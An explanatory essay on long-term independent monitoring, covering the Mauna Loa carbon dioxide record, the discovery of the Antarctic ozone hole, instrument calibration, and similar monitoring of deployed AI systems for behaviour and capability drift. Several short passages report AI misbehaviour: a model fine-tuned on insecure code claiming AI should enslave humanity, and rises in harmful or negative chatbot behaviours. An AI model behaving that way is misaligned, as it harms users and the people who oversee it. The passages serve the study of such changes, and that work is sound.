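# How long-running independent monitoring catches unexpected changes, from carbon dioxide and ozone to deployed AI systems

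## What is baseline monitoring, and how does it differ from a test?

Baseline monitoring is the repeated measurement of one quantity by one method over a long period, whether or not anyone expects the quantity to change. For example, a station on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa has measured carbon dioxide in the air since the late 1950s. No reading there can pass or fail, because the readings aren't checked against a legal limit. Each can be interpreted only by comparison with the others. By contrast, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspects a factory, it tests whether the factory complies with the law. According to EPA's *Monitoring Compliance*, that is the purpose of an inspection whether it is a walk-through of less than half a day or involves weeks of sampling.

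Records of this kind showed that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere and that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning every spring. Since about 2023, researchers have tried similar monitoring on AI systems in public use, because the companies that run those systems can change them at any time.

### Baselines, evaluations and inspections

A baseline is a record of normal values and how much they vary, which people use to judge later changes. The variation matters as much as the values, because people can't recognize an unusually low reading without knowing how low readings usually go. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists who reported the ozone hole in 1985, told UKRI, the British research funder, in a 2021 interview that nobody can tell a one-off event from a systematic change with spot measurements alone. His group had continuous readings from Halley, a station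 in Antarctica, going back to 1956.

Baseline monitoring also depends on location. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs baseline observatories in Alaska, Hawaii and American Samoa, and at the South Pole. NOAA's *In-Situ Measurement Program* explains that the sites are remote so that they sample the "background atmosphere", far from the cities and forests that push local readings up and down.

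Planners use the term more narrowly. The EIA Training Resource Manual's *Terminologies relating to EIA follow-up* (2002), a handout on environmental impact assessment, restricts baseline monitoring to the period before a building project starts. After construction begins, "effects monitoring" looks for changes due to the project, and "compliance monitoring" checks discharges against legal limits. This division works for a dam, which has a construction date, but nobody can set a dividing date for the atmosphere in advance, so measurements continue and extend the baseline.

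A one-off evaluation examines a system thoroughly once, and AI developers usually do this before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such evaluations common and valuable but notes that most take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce real use. The report defines monitoring as any type of measurement once a system is in operation, so a single test a month after release would count. Baseline monitoring also requires repeating the same measurement.

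The results of a single evaluation can go out of date. New York City requires employers who use AI hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether the findings of a bias audit still held after that long. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route the audit had used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly, so the original audit now overstated the bias.

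An inspection checks compliance with existing limits, so it doesn't cover harmful substances that no rule limits. Inspectors often measure nothing. In a full evaluation under the US Clean Air Act, officials review records, look at visible smoke and check the pollution controls. They test chimney emissions only if they have no other way to establish compliance.

Inspections and scheduled checks also leave gaps, and people can learn when those gaps occur. Many American air-pollution monitors run only every third, sixth or twelfth day, on a calendar the EPA has published online. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the days in between, and found significantly worse air when the one-in-six-day monitors were off. Zou attributes the difference to short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's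 Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found the same pattern in fine-particle pollution. At sites that measure every third day, it was on average about 9% higher on off days. At sites that are supposed to measure daily, it was about 4% higher on days when the monitors were offline.

That 4% is harder to interpret, because a daily monitor has no off days for a factory to exploit. The Inspector General raises the possibility that local agencies switch monitors off when they expect bad air, but stresses that the figures don't show malice at any particular site. Monitors breaking down in heavy smoke would produce the same pattern.

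Monitoring is independent when someone other than the party whose product or conduct is at issue runs it, pays for it and publishes it. Much environmental regulation relies on monitoring that isn't independent. The EPA reviews discharge reports that facilities write about themselves, and it offers incentives to firms that find and disclose their own violations. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) point out that if a regulator tolerates gaps in self-reported data, local agencies have a reason to choose when not to measure.

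AI companies also monitor their own systems and see far more than any outsider can, but even when acting in good faith, they may not notice a problem quickly. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model, yet *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that they went undetected for weeks.

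### Three kinds of surprise

Sometimes a change occurs that nobody predicted. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as asserting that AI should enslave humanity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites this among several cases in which the harmful change was a side effect of training. Someone who measures only what theory gives reason to worry about will catch a change like that only by luck.

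People predict other changes but get the place, season or size wrong. The ozone hole was mainly this kind of surprise. Scientists in the 1970s had warned that gases from spray cans might thin the ozone layer, but the loss appeared over Antarctica, in spring, and was much larger than they had expected. The danger in such cases is that people look where they expect the change and distrust readings from anywhere else.

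People also conceal some changes. For example, production of CFC-11, an industrial gas that destroys ozone, continued after a worldwide ban, and no country declared it. Those responsible will not supply the evidence, so it has to come from independent measurements at places and times they do not control.

### Checking the instrument

A long record is only as reliable as the device that produced it. Suppose a woman weighs herself every morning for ten years on the same bathroom scale. The spring slackens, so the scale reads 0.3 kg higher each year. After ten years her log shows a gain of 3 kg, although she weighs the same as she did at the start. This is instrument drift, a slow change in the measuring device that looks like a change in what it measures.

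She could have caught it by putting a 20 kg iron weight on the scale every month. The scale would have read 20.3 kg after one year and 23 kg after ten, and she could have subtracted the error from her own readings. This check is called calibration, and the iron weight is her reference standard. Its weight has to stay the same for the whole ten years.

One morning the scale reads 41 kg, down from 68 the day before. An app connected to the scale keeps the reading in the log but marks it as doubtful, which is called a quality flag. Most likely her daughter stepped on the scale. But suppose the readings then settle at 60 kg and the app flags every one of them. Either the scale has broken or she is ill, and she can't tell which from the log alone, so she needs to check her weight on her doctor's scale. Separate measurements that show whether a surprising reading is real are called validation data.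 They matter most when a change is large, because the software is likely to flag large changes.

Suppose she did fall ill, on 3 March. That date is the change-point, when the process starts to behave differently. Her rule is to see a doctor when her weekly average falls 2 kg below last year's, which happens on 17 March, so the detection delay is two weeks. With a threshold of half a kilo, she would have gone sooner, but she would also have gone many times when she had only skipped dinner. A rule's false alarm rate is how often it reports a change when there has been none. For a given instrument, a shorter delay usually means more false alarms.

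Atmospheric scientists check their instruments against cylinders of compressed air with a known share of carbon dioxide. NOAA's laboratory prepares such cylinders, and NOAA's *About the GGGRN* describes its gas measurements as directly traceable, where possible, to internationally accepted calibration scales. Charles David Keeling began the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record, and *The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) lists his campaign against systematic measurement error as one of the three themes of his career. The paper concludes that the distinction between research and "routine" measurement is not very useful in long-term monitoring.

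Kaplan applies the same discipline to language models, using the analogy of a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, people weigh the same object twice, weigh a known weight, and state the smallest difference the scale can detect. The equivalent of weighing the same object twice is a "null test", in which the researcher questions one unchanged model twice and checks whether the measured difference is zero. Models answer differently each time, so a rise in harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9% may be just noise.

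For deployed AI systems, the instrument is a fixed set of questions and, very often, a second AI model that grades the answers. Kaplan argues that the grader's biases largely cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. If someone updates the grader in between, a shift in scores may come from the grader rather than the system being monitored. A reference standard for this work would be a model whose weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, never change.

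### Carbon dioxide, ozone and CFCs

People and animals breathe out carbon dioxide, plants take it up, and burning coal, oil and gas releases it. It traps heat, so its level affects the climate. Scientists give that level in parts per million (ppm) of dry air. At 420 ppm, 420 of every million molecules in that air are carbon dioxide. They exclude water vapour because humidity changes by the hour and would dilute the other gases by varying amounts.

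Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Near the ground it is a pollutant that irritates the lungs, but most of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up. There it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists measure the total amount overhead in Dobson units (DU). At standard temperature and pressure, 100 DU of ozone would form a layer 1 mm thick. A typical value is around 300 DU, or 3 mm, about the thickness of two stacked coins. A ground station calculates the total from the ultraviolet light that reaches it.

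CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons, are industrial gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. They are so scarce in air that scientists measure them in parts per trillion, or millionths of a ppm. Many last 50 years or more, so the air still holds CFCs from factories that closed decades ago.

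### A model behind an endpoint

A company that deploys a language model usually keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers send requests with the model's name to a network address, called an endpoint, and receive answers from it. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words or word fragments. Customers never hold the model itself, and the company decides which model the name refers to.

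Providers sometimes deliberately change the model behind a name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Customers could learn of these updates by reading the changelog, but the name their programs used to request the model stayed the same.

Other names come with a promise of stability. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a given model name stay fixed, but that the surrounding system can change, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word. These updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists several ordinary reasons for making changes, among them faster hardware, new software and defences against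 users who have found a way round the safety rules. It adds that some providers might quietly switch to a cheaper, less precise version of a model, or to a lighter one at busy hours.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift under a fixed model version. Between June and August, one component of the model's bias halved while a closely related one did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", although outside researchers have only the provider's word that the weights stayed the same.

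Behaviour drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI system responds to the same requests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives an example. In mid-August 2025, tests of ChatGPT-5 in long conversations found roughly ten times more negative behaviours than positive ones. By early October, through the same interface, the ratio had reversed. Different teams ran the two sets of tests, which might explain part of the gap. But both teams also tested the older ChatGPT-4o, and it scored about the same both times, so a real change in ChatGPT-5 is the better explanation.

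Capability drift is a change over time in what a deployed system, or the best available system, can do. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had been degrading image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both models got better at visual tasks but kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The best available system can also improve when a company releases a stronger model, even if no existing endpoint changes.

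Test scores alone do not separate the two kinds of drift. A model that starts refusing chemistry questions will score lower on a chemistry exam even if it knows as much chemistry as before, so anyone keeping such a record has to log refusals separately from wrong answers.

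## How did the Mauna Loa record show that carbon dioxide was rising?

In the early 1950s, scientists generally believed that the level of carbon dioxide in the air varied from place to place. Kurt Buch, a Finnish researcher, put high Arctic air at 150 to 230 ppm, air over the north and middle Atlantic at 310 to 345, and tropical air at 320 to 370. A Scandinavian network that began work around 1955 found similar scatter, although its staff took care to sample in open country. People had suggested since the 19th century that burning coal might raise the level, but nobody could have detected a rise of 1 ppm a year among differences of 100 ppm.

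The scatter also discouraged people from buying better instruments. Keeling recalled in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that most planners of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research campaign that began in July 1957, thought the natural variations were so large that the old chemical methods would always be good enough. This reasoning was circular, because an imprecise method itself produces scatter, which then makes precision seem pointless.

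The Swedish measurements later showed that the chemical method was at fault. Around 1959, Walter Bischof took charge of them and switched to an infrared instrument, and the implausibly low values stopped.

### Nearly the same value everywhere

Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air as a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology. He was studying how carbonate in surface water balances with limestone and with carbon dioxide in the air, so he built an accurate device for measuring the gas. According to *The Early Keeling Curve*, a history by Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where he spent the rest of his career, his readings varied in the city of Pasadena. At Big Sur, on the California coast, he sampled through the day and night and found more carbon dioxide at night, but about 310 ppm every afternoon. He got the same afternoon value in the rainforest of the Olympic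 Peninsula and in the mountain forests of Arizona.

Keeling found the explanation in a book on meteorology. At night the air near the ground is still, so carbon dioxide from plants and soil builds up in it. By afternoon the air is turbulent, so even a sample taken among trees represents a much larger region.

Keeling later gave the constant value as about 315 ppm instead of 310, but the close agreement between his readings was more important. In June 1955 the lowest value he found in the forest at Yosemite was 316.2 ppm, and over barren ground a few miles away he measured 315.9. A method with errors of 10 ppm could not have shown that the two places matched. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* says the wet chemical methods used in earlier studies were considerably less accurate than his.

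### How the measurement works

Keeling's device was a manometer, which measures the pressure of a gas. He collected air in a glass flask and passed it through a trap cooled with liquid nitrogen, where the carbon dioxide froze out. Then he let the carbon dioxide warm up in a small vessel and read its pressure from a column of mercury. The amount of a gas is proportional to its pressure times its volume, divided by its temperature, so the share of carbon dioxide is

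share = (P₂V₂ / T₂) ÷ (P₁V₁ / T₁)

where P₁, V₁ and T₁ are the pressure, volume and temperature of the dry air, and P₂, V₂ and T₂ are those of the carbon dioxide taken from it.

NOAA still calibrates its most important gas cylinders this way. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes a large vessel of about 6 litres and a small one of about 10 cubic centimetres. At 413 ppm, 6 litres of air contains about 2.5 cubic centimetres of carbon dioxide at the same pressure. In the small vessel, that carbon dioxide exerts about a quarter of the original pressure, which is easy to measure accurately. Nitrous oxide freezes out too, so the laboratory measures it separately and subtracts it.

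The method doesn't rely on any other gas standard, but each sample took Keeling more than an hour. For continuous measurement he wanted an infrared analyser, which passes infrared light through a stream of air. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the light, so the signal depends on how much of the gas is in the instrument. The manufacturer had designed the analyser for industry, did not claim it was accurate enough for this purpose, and couldn't lend him one to test. Keeling relied on one of the firm's engineers, who thought it was very sensitive and stable.

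An analyser's signal also changes with temperature, pressure and the condition of the instrument. Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues (1976), in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii*, explain how they dealt with this. Every 20 minutes, a reference gas from a cylinder replaced the outside air for ten minutes. A pen recorded the signal on a paper chart, and staff measured the jump between the two gases. A small drift in the instrument would have moved both readings together, so the jump would have stayed the same.

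The reference gas might change as well, so staff compared each working cylinder 20 or 30 times with more permanent standards at the observatory. They also compared it 30 times with similar standards at Scripps, some before it went to Hawaii and some after it came back. They checked the Scripps standards against cylinders they had measured by manometer.

These checks found two errors. The system of standards had drifted by 0.06 ppm a year. Without a correction, carbon dioxide would have seemed to rise too slowly, by about 7% of the average yearly rise in the 1960s. The cylinders also held carbon dioxide mixed with pure nitrogen instead of air. The analyser responds differently to the two mixtures, which had made the published values about 3 ppm too low. This second error was much larger, but it hardly affected the trend because it lowered every year's value by nearly the same amount.

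### Setting aside local air

The analyser also needed a suitable site. In 1956 Harry Wexler, head of research at the US Weather Bureau, interviewed Keeling and then pressed for measurements on Mauna Loa. The Bureau already had a hut near the summit and planned a larger building lower down where people could live and look after the equipment. The observatory stands at 3,400 m, surrounded by miles of bare lava. Air usually crosses a long stretch of ocean before reaching it, and mixing along the way smooths out the effects of distant cities and forests.

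Mauna Loa is an active volcano, and vents about 4 km uphill from the observatory release carbon dioxide. On some nights the wind carries this gas down in irregular bursts. During the day, warm air rises from the forested lower slopes, where plants have removed some of the carbon dioxide. This typically lowered late-afternoon readings by about 1 ppm, and by as much as 5 ppm in summer. Large midday peaks became more common after a paved road reached the station in 1969, and visitors' cars almost certainly produced a series of them during an open house in January 1971. That March, staff put a locked chain gate across the road, and the number of large peaks fell sharply.

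Keeling's rule was to use only periods when the wind blew downhill or strongly from the side and the reading stayed nearly constant for several hours. NOAA now applies a more exact version by computer. It flags an hour in any of these cases:

- The five-minute averages within the hour vary too much (a standard deviation above 0.30 ppm).
- The hour falls between 11 am and 7 pm, when air from the forests may arrive.
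- The average differs from the previous hour's by more than 0.25 ppm, unless three steady hours come directly before or after.

It also flags hours that pass these tests but are surrounded almost entirely by flagged ones. In 2014, only 38% of hours had no flags. NOAA keeps the data from the flagged hours, along with the flags, so that anyone who disagrees with the selection can make a different one.

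None of these tests checks whether the level is unusually high or low. A rule that rejected high values might have rejected the rise itself. A rise of 2.5 ppm a year is about 0.0003 ppm an hour, roughly a thousandth of the change that would trigger a flag. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa*, software also marks readings that are higher than expected, but a person decides what to do with them.

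### The seasonal cycle, then the rise

Ben Harlin, a meteorologist, and Jack Pales, the observatory's first director, installed the analyser in March 1958. On the first day it recorded 313 ppm, within 1 ppm of what Keeling had told Harlin to expect. Keeling later called the match an accident, because the level rose by more than 1 ppm in April and was higher still in May. Then the power failed for several weeks. When measurements resumed in July, the level was lower than in March, and it fell again in late August. Keeling worried that the readings would be hopelessly erratic.

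The level climbed steadily from November, and almost exactly the same pattern repeated in 1959. Carbon dioxide peaked in May, just before northern trees put out new leaves, fell through the summer as plants took it up, and rose again through autumn and winter. In 2025 the monthly average at Mauna Loa fell about 6 ppm, from 430.2 ppm in May to 424.1 ppm in September.

Keeling (1960), in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, gave further evidence that land plants caused the seasonal cycle. The cycle was larger further north, and he found none in the southern hemisphere, which has less plant-covered land at temperate latitudes. The proportion of carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, also changed as he would expect if plants were adding and removing the gas. He called these conclusions tentative because he had few carbon-13 measurements.

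The same paper reported the rise. Wherever Keeling had more than a year of data, the second year's average was higher than the first year's. At the South Pole, where he had the longest record, carbon dioxide was increasing by about 1.3 ppm a year. Over the northern Pacific, the increase appeared to be between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm a year. Because the cycle was regular, he could estimate the increase this early by comparing each month with the same month a year before.

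The estimate also shows the limits of a short record. The South Pole figure was very close to the rise of about 1.4 ppm a year expected if all the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stayed in the air. A reader might have concluded that the oceans were absorbing none of it, although Keeling warned that a small change in the seasonal cycle could have misled him. By early 1962, with four years of data from Mauna Loa, he could tell that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fuel was staying in the air.

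Since then the rise has sped up. In *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, Betts, Jones and colleagues use Scripps data to give average increases of 0.86 ppm a year in the 1960s, 1.58 in the 1980s and 2.41 in the 2010s. The 2025 annual mean at Mauna Loa, which includes a provisional value for December, was 427.0 ppm, 2.68 ppm higher than in 2024. NOAA's worldwide average for 2025 was close, at 425.62 ppm, according to a NOAA text reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026).

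### Continuous measurement or a survey every ten years

Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps, hired Keeling but had a different plan. He wanted to survey the air and ocean widely, by ship and aircraft, about every ten years. He would not let Keeling travel to Hawaii until the aircraft programme was under way, so Wexler had to send Harlin instead.

Revelle's plan was sensible given what people knew in 1956. He expected the first campaign to provide a reliable baseline that someone could compare with new measurements 10 or 20 years later. If carbon dioxide varied greatly from place to place, measurements from one mountain would reveal little about the world, and a rise would take a decade or more to detect.

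*Keeling Curve Lessons* considers what such a record would look like now, with one point every decade or two. People could reasonably ask whether the later points were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was random. Scripps is defending its own programme here, but the argument is easy to check. Carbon dioxide rose by about 9 ppm in the 1960s, and the seasonal swing was 6 ppm, so a team that measured in May and again ten years later in September would have found a rise of only about 3 ppm. Returning in the same month would solve this, but a team that had never measured continuously might not know how much the month mattered.

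Occasional surveys would probably have revealed the rise eventually, since it has never stopped, but they would have taken longer. Ralph Keeling, Charles David Keeling's son and now the head of the Scripps programme, compared the record with scientists' occasional surveys of a large Atlantic current system. Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008) quotes him as writing that such infrequent measurements would have needed decades to give convincing evidence, whereas the continuous records took a few years.

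### What scientists expected and what they didn't

Some scientists had expected the rise. Guy Callendar, a British engineer, argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide from fuel was building up and warming the air, though he lacked solid evidence of an increase. In 1957 Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess described fossil-fuel burning as a vast geophysical experiment and predicted that the oceans would absorb much of the gas. Callendar's reading of older measurements had suggested that nearly all of it stayed in the air. The Mauna Loa record settled the disagreement in favour of Revelle and Suess.

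Carbon dioxide in the air rose more regularly than almost anyone had expected. Over the long run, the rise fits a simple rule: 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air. Scripps chose 57% to match the two ends of the curve, so the match there isn't evidence for the rule. But the rule also fits between the ends, where the curve steepens as emissions grow.

The rule doesn't hold for single years. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* lists growth at Mauna Loa of 0.49 ppm in 1992 and 2.97 ppm in 1998. That difference is much bigger than any change in emissions could explain. Much of the variation comes from El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that makes tropical land hotter and drier, so plants there absorb less carbon dioxide. In November 2026, the Met Office's *Climate News* forecast a particularly large rise for 2027, partly because of a strong El Niño.

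Two other discoveries needed decades of data, and the programme had not been designed to look for either. In the late 1970s, after nearly 20 years of measurements, Keeling wrote that the size of the seasonal cycle still showed no significant change from year to year. In 1996 he and his colleagues reported that the growing season in the northern hemisphere had become longer. In 1995 they had reported that the hemisphere's lands and seas outside the tropics were absorbing more carbon dioxide than scientists had expected.

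### Two programmes on one mountain

In May 1974 NOAA began its own measurements at Mauna Loa alongside those of Scripps, and both programmes have continued since. They use different analysers, prepare their own reference gases and apply their own rules for excluding readings affected by local air. If one laboratory's reference gas drifted, or its rule favoured high readings, the two records would diverge. Tans and Thoning found that from 1974 to 2019 the two programmes' monthly averages differed by 0.07 ppm on average, while carbon dioxide rose by more than 80 ppm.

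In a single month the gap can be larger. For May 2026, UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) gives 432.00 ppm from Scripps and 432.3 from NOAA. Yet both recorded the same 1.8 ppm increase over the previous May. NOAA uses the differences between the two records to estimate an uncertainty of 0.11 ppm in its yearly growth figures. A laboratory alone can measure how consistent its readings are, but it may miss an error that affects all of them.

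Each programme also checks its own measurements. Every week NOAA staff fill pairs of glass flasks with air, some of them using a portable pump out on the lava, and send them to Colorado for analysis. This can reveal faults in the observatory's pipes or drying equipment that the reference gases would miss. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *How are CO2 Data Processed?*, Scripps ran its original 1958 analyser alongside the new one for a year before replacing it in 2006. Without the overlap, researchers could not have distinguished a small jump in carbon dioxide from a difference between the instruments.

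Even with two teams measuring on Mauna Loa, both records would rise if the volcano slowly released more gas and some of it got past both teams' selection rules. The best protection against that is to measure somewhere else as well. Keeling did so from the beginning at the South Pole, thousands of kilometres from Mauna Loa's vents, and carbon dioxide was rising there too.

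## How did a ground station in Antarctica find the ozone hole?

In the early 1980s, scientists expected CFCs to destroy ozone first at a height of about 40 km. Ozone varies little there, so a loss would soon be noticeable. But only a small part of the ozone overhead lies that high, so the total would hardly change. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the expected fall in total ozone as about 1% per decade, averaged over the globe, or 3 Dobson units out of 300. Keeping an instrument calibrated that precisely is very difficult, so researchers thought it would take ten years or more to detect the fall in total ozone.

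Many of these forecasts came from models that calculated ozone at different heights over a single latitude, 30° north, which is about the latitude of Cairo. In the paper that announced the ozone hole, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985), Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin complained that people often took such results as estimates for the whole world.

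### Looking in the quiet months

In the 1970s, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey (BAS), which runs Halley, looked for an effect of CFCs in readings from February and March. In winter, strong winds called the polar vortex circle Antarctica and isolate the air inside. When the vortex breaks up in spring, ozone-rich air flows in from further north and total ozone jumps. The date of the breakup varies by weeks, so an October average could be high or low for reasons unrelated to CFCs. By late summer the readings are much steadier. Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, described the spring jump and found only small long-term trends at the two stations he studied.

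The ozone loss began in spring. The British Antarctic Survey gives 300 DU as the normal value at Halley in both February and October, but in 1996 the February average was 265 DU and the October average was 149 DU. It was sensible to look for a loss in the quiet months, because it would have shown up there first if CFCs had removed the same small amount of ozone all year round. But people who watched only February would have found the actual loss later and thought it mild.

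### How a Dobson spectrophotometer works

Ozone absorbs short ultraviolet wavelengths strongly and slightly longer ones weakly. The British physicist Gordon Dobson designed an instrument in the 1920s that compares sunlight at two such wavelengths. An observer points it at the sun and turns a dial, which dims the brighter beam until the two match. The dial reading gives the ratio between them, and the total ozone follows from

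log(I₁/I₂) = L₀ − aμX − s

where I₁ and I₂ are the intensities at the shorter and longer wavelengths, and X is the total ozone. L₀ is the value the left side would have above the atmosphere. The number a states how much more strongly ozone absorbs the shorter wavelength, μ is the length of the light's path through the ozone compared with a vertical path, and s corrects for scattering by air.

When the sun is 30° above the horizon, its light crosses about twice as much ozone as it would from directly overhead. At that angle, 300 DU of ozone weakens the shorter wavelength of the most sensitive pair about 12 times as much as the longer one, compared with about 5 times for 200 DU. Haze and dirt dim all the wavelengths by similar amounts, so observers measure two pairs and subtract one result from the other to cancel most of their effect.

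To find L₀, the reading an instrument would give above the atmosphere, observers take readings as the sun rises or sinks, plot them against μ, and extend the straight line back to μ = 0. This method, called a Langley plot, uses the sun as the reference standard. In an oral history interview, Norton's *Jon Shanklin* (1999), Shanklin explained that BAS relied on it because sending an instrument away for comparison with the world standard would have interrupted the record for about two years, and vibration on the voyage might have altered the instrument. But when Farman reviewed the L₀ values for the various BAS instruments in the 1970s, he found that they were inconsistent and recalculated the readings.

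### Two instruments at Halley

By 1981 BAS had one Dobson instrument at each of three stations and no spare, so it couldn't overhaul one without leaving a gap in the measurements. It bought a fourth, number 123, to replace number 31 at Halley. Some accounts say BAS sent number 123 because the readings were low. Shanklin told Norton this was a small part of the reason and BAS had largely planned the purchase anyway.

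In June 1981 Shanklin compared the new instrument with the Met Office's standard. The BAS and Met Office calibrations agreed to within about 10%, which was enough to rule out a gross error. He couldn't expect much closer agreement, because he suspected that the Met Office standard shifted whenever its staff adjusted it.

He then took number 123 to Halley, on his first visit to Antarctica. The hut had room for only one instrument, so he used the new one outside, on a trolley in the snow, at about −12°C. A photograph in MercoPress's *Forty years since the discovery of the ozone hole* (2025) shows him working outside on 22 January 1982.

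The makers had used fused quartz for the prisms because they couldn't get natural quartz. Fused quartz responds to temperature in the opposite direction and about twice as strongly. The corrections they supplied for this were wrong in the Antarctic cold. Shanklin noticed when he scanned across a wavelength that ozone absorbs strongly and found the deepest absorption at the wrong setting. He worked out new corrections, and the two instruments agreed when they ran side by side for a fortnight. The ship then took number 31 away.

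Both instruments recorded low values in October, so a fault in one of them could not explain the decline. But the comparison lasted only two weeks and took place in summer. It could not rule out an error that appeared only in spring, so the team checked for one in other ways. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal pattern. When the observers pointed the instrument slightly out of alignment, the result changed by only a few DU. A careless observer was also an unlikely explanation, because the low values continued even though the observers changed every two years.

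### From the first readings to the paper

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, set up Halley for the International Geophysical Year. Its expedition began measuring ozone there in 1956 to improve weather forecasts and test theories of how the atmosphere circulates. Dobson expected the values to match those from Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, after allowing for the six-month difference in seasons, but in September and October of that first spring they were about 150 DU lower. He suspected a large mistake by the observer or a fault in the instrument. In November the values suddenly rose to the level he had expected. He accepted that the readings were right, and that the vortex lasts longer in the south, only when the same thing happened the next year.

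The low values that surprised Dobson were around 300 DU, about twice the October average 40 years later. Some people have nonetheless cited his surprise as evidence that the ozone hole existed before CFCs could have caused it. A French station reported much lower values, 110 to 120 DU, in 1958 using photographic plates. According to NOAA, measurements with Dobson instruments at several other Antarctic stations that year did not confirm those values. BAS puts the error of the photographic method at 20 to 50%.

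Shanklin joined BAS in 1977. One of his tasks was to convert the readings in a backlog of handwritten sheets from the stations into ozone amounts. Typists entered the figures, and he wrote programs to process them. Many entries were wrong. Typists confused ones with sevens, and observers sometimes misread the dial as 1020 instead of 980. Observers also wrote down the time on the station's kitchen clock instead of universal time, which gave the wrong position for the sun and so the wrong μ. Shanklin corrected a reading if one plausible mistake explained it, or if two mistakes did and he was certain of both. He deleted it if he had to assume three.

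In 1983 BAS was preparing an open day. The newspapers were reporting that spray cans and the supersonic airliner Concorde might damage the ozone layer, and Shanklin, who thought this unlikely, wanted to reassure visitors by showing that recent values matched those from earlier decades. For most of the year they did, but the spring values looked lower. (His memory of the date has varied. In 1999 he placed the open day in the late 1970s.)

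Farman wasn't persuaded. He told Shanklin that October values depended on when the vortex broke up, so one low year proved nothing. Ozone was low again the next October, but Farman still had doubts. Meanwhile, Shanklin worked through more of the backlog, concentrating on Halley.

The graph that convinced the team showed the lowest 11-day average of each spring, which depends less than a monthly average on when the vortex breaks up. Suppose ozone stays at 200 DU until the breakup and then rises to 350. If the vortex breaks up after 10 October, the October average is about 300 DU. If it breaks up in November, the October average is 200 DU, even though ozone inside the vortex was the same in both years. The lowest 11-day average is 200 DU in both cases. Averaging over 11 days also prevents a single bad reading from setting the year's value. The graph showed the spring minimum falling steadily.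 In a comment on the climate science blog RealClimate, Shanklin wrote that this plot persuaded Farman.

Shanklin wrote up the decline in a draft dated 2 November 1984. His colleagues Farman and Brian Gardiner checked some of the calculations by hand and asked him to check the data once more. Farman wanted to be sure they had thought of every possible error and didn't want to publish the observations without an explanation. Gardiner pressed him to finish. The paper reached *Nature* on Christmas Eve and appeared on 16 May 1985.

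Researchers compared the station's ozone readings from 16 observing seasons between 1957 and 1973 with those from four seasons between 1980 and 1984, and added provisional readings for October 1984. The October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, but the March readings still showed no sign of a change. In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues put the average loss in the springs of the early 1980s at about 30%.

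The team allowed for an error of 30 DU either way, which they called very generous. A fall of 100 DU was well outside that range. Scientists had predicted a loss of 3 DU in a decade, which would have been far too small for Halley to detect.

### Luck and design

Halley was very well placed for detecting ozone loss, though the planners of the 1950s hadn't chosen it for that purpose. At 76° south, it gets usable sunlight earlier than the South Pole, where the sun stays too low for measurements until much of the spring loss is over. The centre of the ozone hole also tends to lie towards the Atlantic, on Halley's side of the continent. The other British station in the 1985 paper, on the Argentine Islands, is further north, near the edge of the vortex. Ozone there could change by 50% or more from one day to the next, which made the decline harder to see.

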